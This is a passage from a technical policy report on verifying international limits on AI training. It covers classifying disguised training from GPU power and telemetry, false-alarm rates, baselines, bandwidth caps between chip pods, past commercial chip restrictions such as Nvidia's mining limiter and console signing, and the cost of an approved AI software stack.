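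The difference in power draw also matters to people who plan data centres. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres, which found that training left only about 3 per cent of power capacity spare because its peaks were synchronised, compared with about 21 per cent for inference.

Changes to the stored weights would be the most direct evidence of training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a guarantee processor could save snapshots of a chip's memory and compare them with what the operator declared. If two snapshots of a model have the same hash, its weights are the same at both times. But an operator can train a copy instead, so the snapshots would have to cover all of the memory, and somebody would have to work out what each part was for. The classification experiments below measured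 power, utilisation and similar signals, and didn't check for changes to the weights.

### Classifying ordinary and disguised workloads

The early studies assumed that operators were not hiding their workloads. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) used more than 17,000 series of GPU measurements, including utilisation, memory use and temperature, from jobs running ten known neural networks. Copos and Peisert (2020), Köhler and colleagues (2021) and Karimi and colleagues (2024) studied power signatures on high-performance computing systems. According to Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), such signatures identify workloads, but all three studies assumed an honest operator.

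Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, systematically tested whether disguised training could be detected. They recorded 1,404 runs of about 150 workloads on nine models of Nvidia GPU, including 421 runs of disguised training. They took nine readings a second that the GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier, a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer), distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy across all the runs. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99 per cent every time.

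Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them. The last column below shows results from the more useful test, in which the classifier had been trained on other disguises but not on the one being tested.

| Type of disguise | Detected by a classifier trained only on ordinary work | Detected after training on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip is | 6–96% | 59–100% |
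| Using less memory or imitating other software | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several GPUs | 72–100% | 100% |
| Designed with full knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

A high score on honest workloads is therefore weak evidence of performance on disguised ones. The results for several GPUs are encouraging, since a large training run needs many chips and the traffic between them provides more evidence. But these tests used at most eight GPUs.

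Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the readings are genuine, but they come from software that a data centre's owner can control. The owner could falsify them unless secure hardware protected them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a newer Nvidia GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models it hadn't been trained on.

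The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this stage, so the arithmetic units have less to do and power briefly dips. They made another 680 recordings with four kinds of disguise. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of three kinds even when each was left out of its training data, but only 48 to 88 per cent of the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a separate rule to detect the dip raised the rate for the fourth kind to at least 98 per cent.

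Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises mostly failed, even though they reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The 20 per cent slowdown that Scher and Thiergart thought might be enough therefore looks too low for a chip with a probe on its power cable. But a 69 per cent reduction makes a run take only about 3.3 times as long, far short of the 100-fold target. A state could put far more effort into finding a disguise than two researchers did, and if it found one that worked, the slowdown alone probably wouldn't deter it.

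A meter on the building's power supply would require less access than a probe on every GPU, and Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach in simulation. Their method follows the training cycle as its speed drifts. With at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute periods. Only one of eight disguises, in an extreme form, hid a large share of the five-minute periods of training. Its strongest version hid 73 per cent of them, but within a day the method still caught 87 per cent of the runs disguised this way.

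That disguise also increased the computation needed for training. In small tests with a model of 30 million weights, its two versions needed 93 and 267 per cent more computation to reach the same error. It is unclear whether disguising the training of frontier models would require a similar increase. The simulated inference is also a weak point, because Kimpson and colleagues had to design it themselves and haven't compared it with measurements from a real facility. They warn that batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the cycle, in which case inspectors would need a meter on the chips' side of the batteries. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to circumvent off-chip sensors in general until much more research has been done.

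Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge. Reinforcement learning already combines them, because the model generates many answers between weight updates. Forward-only training has no backward pass to detect and may look like inference throughout.

### False alarms among lawful jobs

Even a fairly accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs a day, and ten of them are prohibited training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent and caught 98.9 per cent of training. If each job counts as one test, the classifier would flag about 306 of the 9,990 lawful jobs and probably all ten prohibited ones, so only about one alarm in 32 would be real.

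The company could reduce the false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a job, but it would then miss more training jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so users can choose how high it must be to flag a job without retraining the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider would.

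The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. If inspectors ask the customer for an explanation, 306 false alarms a day is a staffing problem, but with an automatic disallow list, the chip would stop 306 lawful jobs a day. Petrie and Aarne include infrequent false positives among their design goals for the guarantee processor because each false positive can disrupt legitimate work.

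Repeated checks can help, but only if the same error doesn't keep recurring, and a lawful job that resembles training in one minute will probably resemble it in the next. If each five-minute period is judged separately with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a compliant data centre would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive periods and raised an alarm only when the total was strong enough. This produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. They caution that errors at a real facility could be more correlated than in their simulation.

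### Recording a baseline

Scher and Thiergart's main solution to disguised training is to give inspectors temporary access to the code. The operator runs its usual approved workloads while inspectors confirm that they are inference and record signals such as power draw and network activity. Inspectors then no longer need the code, as long as the signals stay close to the recordings. A cheating operator would have to make training look like a particular approved service on the same machines, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

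They rate this as highly feasible within two years. But inspectors would need access again after every major software change, and they might struggle to confirm that the code they read was the code running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site and have limited contact with their home countries, which would help protect the operator's secrets.

Kimpson tested the allow-list approach on one H200 GPU running a small language model with 168 million weights. He fitted a statistical model only to recordings of the approved work, which was processing prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods that contained training, including disguised training. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds.

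The false-alarm results are less informative. Kimpson reports one alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work, but the GPU was idle for about 8.35 of those hours. The remaining half-hour of text generation produced no alarms, but that is too short a period to rule out a rate as high as six an hour.

Recording on the monitored chip seems to account for much of the success, because an ordinary classifier trained on recordings from that chip did nearly as well. Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had trained on their own recordings. One, trained only on ordinary workloads, completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the GPU. The other, also trained on disguises, caught that run but classified every period of prompt reading as training. The recording equipment and workloads differed, so these results don't show which approach is better, but they do show that a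 classifier can behave unpredictably outside the conditions it was trained on.

A baseline check works much like an allow list enforced from outside the chip. An alarm means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and when he left prompt reading out of the baseline, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. New kinds of work would therefore have to wait until inspectors had recorded them in the baseline.

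Inspectors would notice those alarms, but other mistakes in the baseline are harder to spot. Kimpson used one set of recordings to define normal work and another to decide how unusual a signal must be to trigger an alarm. When he included idle time only in the second set, the alarm threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 training episodes, with no false alarms to suggest a problem. Including training in either set could also make the monitor miss it later. He recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and then run known training to check that the alarm works. This test training should closely resemble what an operator might hide, because a faulty monitor can still catch obvious cases.

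Baselines may also need recordings from several days. In a rough test, a baseline recorded during a few minutes of text generation flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. An operator serving many models would need a much larger baseline than Kimpson's, and nobody has measured what that would require.

### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

Limiting the data that chips can exchange would make large training runs inefficient without anyone having to recognise training. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into "pods" of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a pod would communicate at full speed, but the pod's connection to the outside would carry little more than text.

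This works because large training runs usually put copies of the model on many groups of chips. Each group processes different examples, and the groups combine their gradients after every step. Copies used for inference can answer different customers without communicating with one another.

Suppose several pods train a 70-billion-weight model together, and each step takes ten seconds of computation. Each pod can send one megabyte a second, which is enough for 250,000 tokens of text a second at four bytes each. The gradients are 140 gigabytes, so sending them once takes about 39 hours. Training would be about 14,000 times slower, whatever code the chips were running.

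Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could impose such limits in less than a year, without access to the code, by using existing network equipment, physical inspections and cameras. The limits would also make it easier to account for how the chips are used. An operator might declare a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they recomputed some results. Inspectors would then have to check that the extra operations weren't part of another run. This check would matter much less if the pod physically couldn't take part in a larger run.

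The limits can also hinder lawful users, because a connection fast enough for text may be too slow for images or video. A pod could still train a model on its own. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 128 H100s would take about 60 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a former US rule required developers to report a training run. But they could fine-tune an existing model much sooner, and faster chips would shorten the 60 years unless each pod had fewer of them.

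Advances in distributed training are the main threat to this approach. Pods can train separately for many steps before sharing their accumulated weight changes, and they can compress those changes before sending them. The table continues the example above, with hypothetical values for both methods.

| What the pods share | Computing time between exchanges | Time to send | Total time compared with unrestricted training |
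|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, after every step | 10 seconds | 39 hours | About 14,000 times |
| Everything, after every 500 steps | 83 minutes | 39 hours | 29 times |
| Data compressed 100-fold, after every 500 steps | 83 minutes | 23 minutes | 1.3 times |

These figures assume the model learns as much from each step as it would with constant communication. If it learns less, the run needs more steps, so the protection depends on how well developers can train with infrequent, compressed exchanges. Forward-only training could need even less bandwidth, since the pods might need to exchange only scores and random seeds, but it currently requires far more computation for pre-training.

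Distributed training also makes it harder to exempt small data centres from monitoring. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could work together on a large training run, and that inspectors may have to monitor sites with only hundreds of chips. Scher says an international agreement might ban research into decentralised training because it would undermine verification. Such a ban could be hard to enforce, because he cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic advances used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, and he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

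## How software restrictions on commercial chips have fared

Companies have sold many devices that restrict what software they run, and owners have had years to test those restrictions. The makers mostly wanted to stop piracy or control who bought their products, which limits how far the results apply to AI.

### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying large numbers of graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. Miners compete to repeat one calculation, called a hash, as fast as possible. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Other programs would run normally, so this was a disallow list with a single entry. Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for professional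 miners at the same time.

TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes an Nvidia spokesman as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the card's limit on mining speed.

Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining with the RTX 3060 held for less than a month before Nvidia itself broke it. In March 2021 the company published a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. It told TechRadar, in *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people who already had it could keep using it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reports that cards shipped from mid-May would refuse older drivers, including the faulty one, but this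 didn't affect cards already sold. Petrie warns of the same weakness in AI chips if a firmware release is faulty.

Nvidia then extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that these would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label and that cards already bought would keep their full speed.

The later versions of Nvidia's mining limit lasted about a year against companies that wrote mining software. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, one program had already restored cards to 70 per cent of full speed when the company NiceHash restored an RTX 3080 Ti completely, raising it from 85–88 million hashes a second to 117 million. Some owners of other models saw no improvement. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates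 the announcement to early May 2022. Soon afterwards, Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported NiceHash's claim that every RTX 30 series card was now fully or 90 per cent unlocked.

Criminals also tried to force Nvidia to remove the limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* describes how a group called Lapsus$ stole data from the company and threatened to publish it unless Nvidia complied. Nvidia refused, and the group leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees. Whoever holds the signing keys for an AI allow list would presumably attract more capable attackers than Lapsus$.

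Ethereum stopped using graphics cards for mining on 15 September 2022, while Nvidia's mining limit was still in place. About a month later, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that a new driver no longer contained the limit, although the release notes didn't mention the change. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed this with a test on an RTX 3080 Ti, which sped up from 75 to over 103 million hashes a second when mining a currency similar to Ethereum. It is hard to say whether the limit ever got more cards to gamers, because mining profits and card prices were both falling by 2022.

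### Why training is a harder target than mining

Every Ethereum miner had to compute the same function, because the rest of the network checked the answers and rejected any that were wrong. Miners could rewrite their code but couldn't change the function it computed. According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the RTX 3060's mining limit applied only to Ethereum's algorithm and closely related ones. Games don't need to compute that function, so Nvidia could look for it with little risk of slowing them down.

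Nobody checks a training run in this way. A developer can change the network design, the number format, the order of the steps or the learning method, as long as the resulting model is useful. Training also shares most of its arithmetic with inference, which the chip has to allow. A disallow list for training would therefore have to detect a much wider variety of workloads, and the risk of blocking lawful work would be much greater.

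A disallow list for AI would also need to slow prohibited work by more. A 50 per cent cut in speed only doubles the time a job takes, far short of Scher and Thiergart's 100-fold target. Nvidia's list had an easier workload to detect and a more modest goal, and it still failed. This is evidence against disallow lists, but perhaps not strong evidence, because miners who got around the restriction were still buying Nvidia's cards, so the company had little to lose.

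### Apple's Neural Engine

Apple has put an accelerator called the Neural Engine in its phone chips since 2017 and its Mac chips since 2020. It has never published the engine's instruction set. Developers normally give a model to Core ML, Apple's public framework, which decides whether to run it on the CPU, the GPU or the Neural Engine. Core ML resembles the limited framework that Petrie and Aarne describe, except that Apple wasn't trying to prevent training.

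Kumaresan (2026), in *Orion*, bypassed Core ML and used Apple's Neural Engine to train a 110-million-weight transformer on simple children's stories. On an M4 Max, a chip in Apple's more powerful Macs, 1,000 training steps took 22 minutes. The engine ran the forward pass and passed the errors back through the layers, while the CPU computed the weight gradients and updated the weights. The engine therefore did roughly two-thirds of the matrix arithmetic.

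The run didn't produce a useful language model, and Kumaresan doesn't claim that it did. *Orion* gives the final loss as 8.9 in one place and 9.6 in another. Choosing at random from the model's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.4, so the model had barely started to learn. An earlier version of the software reached a loss of 6.2 in the same number of steps, which took 85 minutes. Kumaresan attributes the difference in loss to the order of the training examples.

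The engine has something like read-only weights, because it treats a model's weights as a fixed part of the compiled program. This suits inference but slows training. In Kumaresan's first version, recompiling took 4.2 seconds of each 5.1-second training step. In the second version, the equivalent work took half a second of a 1.3-second step. Fixed weights therefore made each step take nearly six times as long in the first version and about 1.6 times as long in the second. Even in the second version, the training computation itself ran at less than 4 per cent of the engine's measured peak speed.

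Those figures suggest that an interface built for inference is a weak barrier to a determined programmer. Kumaresan worked alone, starting from other people's reverse engineering, and counted 20 undocumented restrictions on what the engine would accept, 14 of them new. But no one was defending the engine against training. Apple's chips also have a GPU that anyone may use for training, so Apple had no reason to spend money on blocking it.

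### What Apple's signature vouches for

Apple's Neural Engine runs only signed programs, which seems similar to an allow list. Bryngelson (2026), in *Apple Neural Engine*, studied this mechanism by measuring several Apple chips and reverse-engineering the software that controls them. Apple hasn't documented the mechanism, so the details could change with an update.

Before a program reaches the engine, a driver in the operating system makes three checks, which Bryngelson describes in the chapter *Security and isolation*:

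1. The signature matches the bytes of the compiled program.
2. The file on disk is one that the system trusts.
3. An app trying to use a program already loaded on the engine has the same identity as the app that loaded it.

The engine's firmware then checks the program's structure, such as whether parts of it overlap in memory. None of these checks concerns what the program is for. Another chapter, *Software stack*, shows that the signature comes from a system service on the device itself, so nobody at Apple needs to have looked at the program. The signature seems to show that Apple's software prepared the program and that nobody has altered it since.

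The training results support this reading. Kumaresan's backward passes ran on the engine, and Bryngelson found that an ordinary program can access the engine without special permission from Apple. Bryngelson repeated a training run on two generations of chip and got final accuracies within 0.001 of each other. Open-source software that accompanies the guide also runs the weight update on the engine, which *Orion* does not.

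A signature on a certified AI package would have to show more than this, because the signer would have to review the program before signing it. The chip's check could be almost identical. If an authority let an automatic service sign any program that compiled correctly, the allow list would give it no control over training.

### The training that Apple allows

Apple tells developers that they can use Core ML to retrain or fine-tune a model on a person's own device, which contradicts Kumaresan's claim that Core ML doesn't support on-device training. Apple's *Model Personalization* gives the example of an app that gets better at recommending a customer's usual coffee. The function for updating a model on the device, documented in Apple's *MLUpdateTask*, has been available since iOS 13, released in 2019.

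Big Nerd Ranch's *What's New in Core ML* explains that when Apple introduced this training, apps could update only convolution and fully connected neural-network layers, although they could backpropagate errors through many other kinds. It is unclear whether these updates run on the Neural Engine or on the chip's other processors.

The restriction has since become less important. In Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), engineers advise developers to use a newer framework, Core AI, for new neural network work. Apple presents Core AI as a way to run inference on all three processors. For training, the engineers recommend MLX, a more flexible tool that runs on the GPU.

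Core ML's update function is an interesting model for an AI allow list because it permits a specified kind of training instead of blocking all training. An authority could certify a package that adapts a few layers to a customer's data and leaves the rest fixed. Even a small update could be harmful, however, since fine-tuning can work by adjusting very few parameters.

### Chips built for inference

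A more drastic option is to sell chips that lack the hardware for training. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, which it began using in 2015, was for inference only, and its second, in 2017, could also train models. The first chip did its matrix arithmetic on 8-bit integers, whereas developers usually train with more precise numbers. But low precision may not be a lasting obstacle, since Sarkar and colleagues pre-trained a small language model whose weights were all 8-bit integers.

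Amazon sells Inferentia chips for inference and Trainium chips for training, but the second-generation Inferentia has the same core design as the first Trainium, and developers program both with the same software kit. The two chips differ mostly in how they connect to other chips and in what Amazon supports, so Inferentia2 is weak evidence that a manufacturer can design a chip that is unable to train models.

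Groq's inference chips are more specialised. Each first-generation chip has about 230 megabytes of very fast memory and no slower memory attached, so storing a 70-billion-weight model at one byte per weight takes about 300 chips. Training with Adam commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, including the gradients and running averages, so training the same model would take nearly 5,000 chips, not counting those needed to store intermediate results. This would make little financial sense while GPUs are for sale, but a state might do it if GPUs were unavailable.

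There is no well-known case of anyone pre-training a large language model on either company's inference chips. This is weak evidence that the chips can't be used for training, since anyone who wanted to train could buy a better chip. Forward-only methods such as MeZO further weaken the distinction between inference and training chips, because a chip that can run a model and accept new weights can probably fine-tune it with these methods, though slowly. Inference chips can also generate the answers for reinforcement learning while a smaller number of training chips update the weights.

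If a feature is left out of the hardware, no stolen key or faulty update can restore it. A chip built with too little memory for training, for example, will always have too little. But the approach is inflexible for the same reason, and it can't affect the millions of general-purpose GPUs that already exist.

### Signed software on consoles and phones

Game consoles and iPhones have the longest public record of allow lists on mass-produced chips. The maker signs approved software, and the device runs only software with that signature. The people who attacked these restrictions were mostly hobbyists, security researchers and sellers of piracy tools.

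| Device | How long the list held | What broke or preserved it |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 (2006) | About four years | Hackers worked out Sony's private signing key |
| Nintendo Switch (2017) | About a year | Researchers found a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code, which Nintendo could fix only in new consoles |
| iPhone 4S to iPhone X (2011–2017) | Months at a time, as hackers broke each version and Apple repaired it | In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the permanent start-up code, which Apple couldn't repair |
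| Xbox One (2013) | At least a decade without a publicly known break that let owners run copied games | Strong security in the chip, and probably a developer mode that gave hobbyists a lawful way to run their own programs |

These restrictions have varied widely in how well they held. The Xbox One shows that a careful maker can keep an allow list intact for longer than most AI chips stay useful at the frontier. Nvidia supplied the Switch's processor, and the Switch's record is a reason for caution about the chip supplier. Smith, discussing the revised mining limit, mentions the Switch as a source of Nvidia's experience with this kind of security, but researchers had published the flaw in its processor three years earlier.

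The restrictions on two of the four devices failed because of flaws in permanent start-up code. Makers store this code where nobody can change it so that an attacker can't replace it, but this also prevents them from fixing flaws in it. Baker and colleagues fear that on-chip mechanisms for AI could have unrepairable flaws of this kind.

Console makers could also ban a modified console from their online services, which deprived its owner of much of the console's use. Periodic licences would give an AI authority similar leverage, but only if the attack that removed the allow or disallow list did not also disable the licence check.

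Apple's App Store is a closer parallel to certification than the Neural Engine's signature because human reviewers examine an app before Apple signs it. In August 2020, Epic Games switched on a payment system that it had hidden in an approved version of its game Fortnite, and Apple removed the game the same day. The review had missed a dormant feature in a program that millions of people used. Apple found out because Epic announced it, which a developer who hid a training function in a certified package would not do.

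Apple also lets companies sign apps for their own employees without review. In January 2019 it discovered that Facebook had used this permission to distribute a data-collecting app to the public, and it revoked Facebook's certificate. Revocation was quick and effective, which is encouraging for an authority that can reach the devices. But it also disabled Facebook's internal apps, and a body regulating a state's data centres might hesitate to impose such a broad penalty.

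### Intel's list of approved enclave developers

Intel once ran an allow list on its processors that resembles the AI proposals more closely than the consoles' restrictions do. In 2015 it introduced enclaves, protected areas of memory that the rest of the computer, including the operating system, isn't supposed to read. To run an enclave with full protection, a developer needed a commercial agreement with Intel, which then added the developer's signing key to a list. Developers could run unapproved enclaves only in a test mode without the usual protection.

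Intel approved developers by name rather than certifying each program, so here too the signature showed who a program came from. Intel gave up this control in stages, without a famous attack forcing it to, and later processors let the computer's owner choose whose approval counts. When Linux developers added support for enclaves in 2021, they supported only those later processors, partly because they didn't want Intel deciding which programs could run on other people's machines.

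Customers and software developers had enough influence to loosen a rule that the hardware could enforce, even though the rule covered only one specialised feature. An authority that wanted to approve all AI software would meet the same objection on a much larger scale. Unlike Intel, it would have the force of law, but it would also depend on the cooperation of chip makers and the programmers who maintain the software stack.

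Confidential computing, which uses enclaves and similar features to protect data in use, has a mixed record. In 2025, several academic teams with physical access to the hardware used cheap equipment to defeat it on recent server processors. The kind of enclosure Petrie and Aarne describe is meant to prevent that access.

### Digital rights management

Scher's closest precedent for restricting chips to approved models is digital rights management (DRM), which uses cryptographic checks to stop people from copying or using films, music and software without permission. DVD encryption was introduced in 1996 and broken in 1999. Its Blu-ray successor appeared in 2006, and hackers were publishing keys for it within about a year. Nvidia's mining limit is arguably DRM too. Smith (2021) called it "essentially a software security/DRM system" in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without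 Anti-Mining Throttle*.

Scher cites *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2003 paper by Biddle and colleagues. The paper argues, roughly, that once one skilled person has made an unprotected copy of a protected film, everyone else can share it without defeating the protection themselves.

How far this applies to AI depends on what the list protects. A model's weights are a file that can be copied like a film, so if somebody extracts the weights of a restricted model, anyone with a copy and an unrestricted chip can run them. When the list instead stops a chip from running unapproved code, a developer who wants to train on 10,000 restricted chips has to defeat the restriction on each one, because chips can't be copied over the internet.

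That distinction stops helping when an attack is easy to copy. NiceHash had to find its way around the mining limit only once, and thousands of owners could then use it by running its software. A flaw that requires someone to open each server and work on each chip is a much smaller problem, because the effort grows with the number of chips. It seems more useful to ask how well an attack on a proposed restriction scales than whether anyone can break the restriction, since a sufficiently well-funded attacker probably can.

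DRM also looks more successful by the standards of the companies that use it than by a regulator's. A game publisher often earns much of its money in the first weeks after release, so protection that lasts two months may pay for itself, and the publisher can tolerate a few customers copying the game anyway. But an AI treaty could fail completely if one data centre trained a forbidden model.

### Differences from a treaty

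In all of these cases, the owner had the device at home or at work, with unlimited time and no witnesses or inspections. A treaty could put chips in known buildings with seals and cameras, where inspectors would compare the software on a sample of machines with the approved version. Some of the attacks on consoles left changes that this comparison would probably have found, but we can't infer from console history how often inspectors would catch a better-hidden change.

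The attackers were also much weaker than the ones Scher and Thiergart have in mind. Students, hobbyists and a cryptocurrency company broke most of these restrictions on small budgets. The makers weighed each extra month of protection against its cost and sometimes decided against it. A government that believed its security depended on the list would spend more, but so would a government trying to get around it, and the commercial record doesn't show which would succeed.

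The public record is biased toward breaks that someone had a reason to publicize. Hobbyists publish their successes, and NiceHash had a product to advertise. An intelligence agency that could run its own code on an Xbox One would have had no reason to tell anyone. The best result this record can show for a restriction is that no break is publicly known, which might be very weak evidence that the restriction would hold against a state.

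## What it would cost to replace the AI software stack

Apple and the console makers each restricted a handful of chips that they controlled themselves. Banning backpropagation in data centres would be a much larger job. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably require replacing the present AI software stack with approved libraries, but they don't estimate the cost. Comparable projects give a rough idea, although none had to produce a stack that could withstand a hostile owner.

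### How many operators a library would need

PyTorch 2.6.0 has about 1.28 million lines of Python and 0.9 million of C++, according to the line count that accompanies Debian's copy of PyTorch's *IRs*. This count excludes Nvidia's cuBLAS, driver and firmware.

In 2021, PyTorch's main list of operators had 2,055 entries. Many were near-duplicates, such as a version of addition that accepts a single number in place of a table. Without those, 1,215 operators remained. Of these, 557 made up the core of what users call, and about 300 of those weren't built from other operators.

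PyTorch also publishes two smaller sets of operators, so that people who write compilers for new chips don't have to support every one. PyTorch's *IRs* (2022) lists about 190 operators in the larger set, Core ATen, and about 120 in the smaller one, Prims, and warns that both will grow. In the forum thread *Where to PrimTorch's operator list?*, a user who had read of about 250 primitive operations was surprised to find only about 120.

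Other projects define similar numbers of operations. ONNX, an open format for moving models between frameworks, has about 210 general operators in version 1.24, plus 19 for older methods such as decision trees. OpenXLA's *StableHLO*, a common language between frameworks and compilers, has about 100.

| List | Entries | Features that matter for a ban on training |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's main list in 2021 | 2,055 | At least 78 backward operators |
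| Core ATen | About 190 | Seven backward operators, none of them for matrix multiplication |
| Prims | About 120 | No backward operators, but no matrix multiplication either |
| ONNX | About 210 | Four separate experimental operators for training, one of them called "Gradient" |
| StableHLO | About 100 | "Custom calls" that bring in operations from outside the list |

Around 200 operators therefore seems a reasonable guess for the size of an approved library. An authority could remove the seven backward operators from Core ATen or the four training operators from ONNX in an afternoon, but developers could still build a language model's backward pass from matrix multiplication and transposition.

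The shortest lists also make programs slower. Prims has no matrix multiplication, so a program limited to it would have to multiply individual numbers and then add up the products. The matrix multiplication from the first section would produce about 34 billion products. Storing them at two bytes each would take 69 gigabytes, most of an H100's memory, for one step of one layer. A compiler can avoid this by recognising the pattern and substituting a matrix-multiplication kernel, but then the authority has to approve both the kernel and the compiler.

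An authority would have to remove custom calls from StableHLO or approve each use of them. OpenXLA provides custom calls for quick experiments and for operations specific to one manufacturer's chips, so either choice would hurt the people who most need new code.

### How kernels multiply

Each operator needs many kernels. Microsoft's *Supported Operators and Data Types* covers ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's program for running models in the ONNX format. It has a separate entry for each combination of operator, operator version and type of hardware, and each entry lists the supported number formats. Even `Abs`, which only removes minus signs, has at least six number formats in its entry for ordinary processors.

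The definitions of operations change as well. ONNX has had five versions of addition and ten of `Cast`, which converts numbers from one format to another. Its documentation now covers numbers stored in 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits. New chips are one reason for these smaller formats. Nvidia added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with the H100's generation and 4-bit with Blackwell. New chips also make old kernels obsolete. The fastest matrix-multiplication code for an H100 uses instructions that Blackwell chips don't have.

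As an illustration, suppose the approved library has 200 operators, each in 4 number formats for 5 types of chip. That makes 4,000 kernels to review. If an authority instead certifies 10 models on 3 types of server, it has 30 packages to review.

Comparing 4,000 kernels with 30 packages overstates the saving, because each package contains many kernels. If a model uses 20 operators in one number format, the 30 packages contain up to 600 kernels, and fewer if models on the same server share them. The saving in kernels is then roughly sevenfold, which is still useful. Kernels specialised for different sizes of data would raise both totals.

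The more important saving is that reviewers have less to prove. For a package, they need to show that one fixed program doesn't train anything. For the library, checking all 4,000 kernels isn't enough, because harmless kernels can be combined to perform a training run. Somebody also has to write rules for combining them and a checker that enforces those rules on programs nobody has seen. A package needs hardly any new code, since the authority can certify the program a company already runs, with some features removed.

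However, the narrow allow list is cheap because it forbids almost everything. Its 30 packages cover only ten models on three types of server, so nobody can run another model, use another type of server or offer customers their own fine-tuned versions. The chips also can't train models, simulate proteins or run newly written kernels. Every exception adds packages, and enough exceptions would make the list as expensive as the library.

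### How long rival stacks have taken

Several companies have tried to give developers an alternative to Nvidia's software, mainly to run existing PyTorch programs on different chips. An approved library would have to do the same for developers to keep their programs.

AMD released ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, in 2016. PyTorch began offering ready-made versions for ROCm in 2021, as a beta. After five months of tests, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in December 2024 that bugs made it impossible to train models on AMD's MI300X without special fixes. AMD has since repaired many of these bugs. ROCm therefore took more than eight years to become a serious option for training, even though AMD had a strong commercial reason to hurry.

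Google's own engineers mostly used JAX rather than PyTorch, so the software for its chips, called TPUs, developed around JAX. Business Standard's *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help* reported in December 2025 that most outside developers couldn't get TPUs to match Nvidia's performance without "significant, extra engineering work". Software for running PyTorch on TPUs already existed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, SemiAnalysis reported that research teams at Meta used it from 2020 to 2023, after which Meta cancelled the contracts.

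Google's second attempt, TorchTPU, seems to have gone much better. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) say in *TorchTPU* that a developer should be able to change one setting to "tpu" and run an existing training program without modifying its core. They attached TorchTPU to PyTorch through a connection point that PyTorch already provides for new hardware. An authority could probably attach an approved library at the same point, in which case programs that used only approved operators would need little rewriting.

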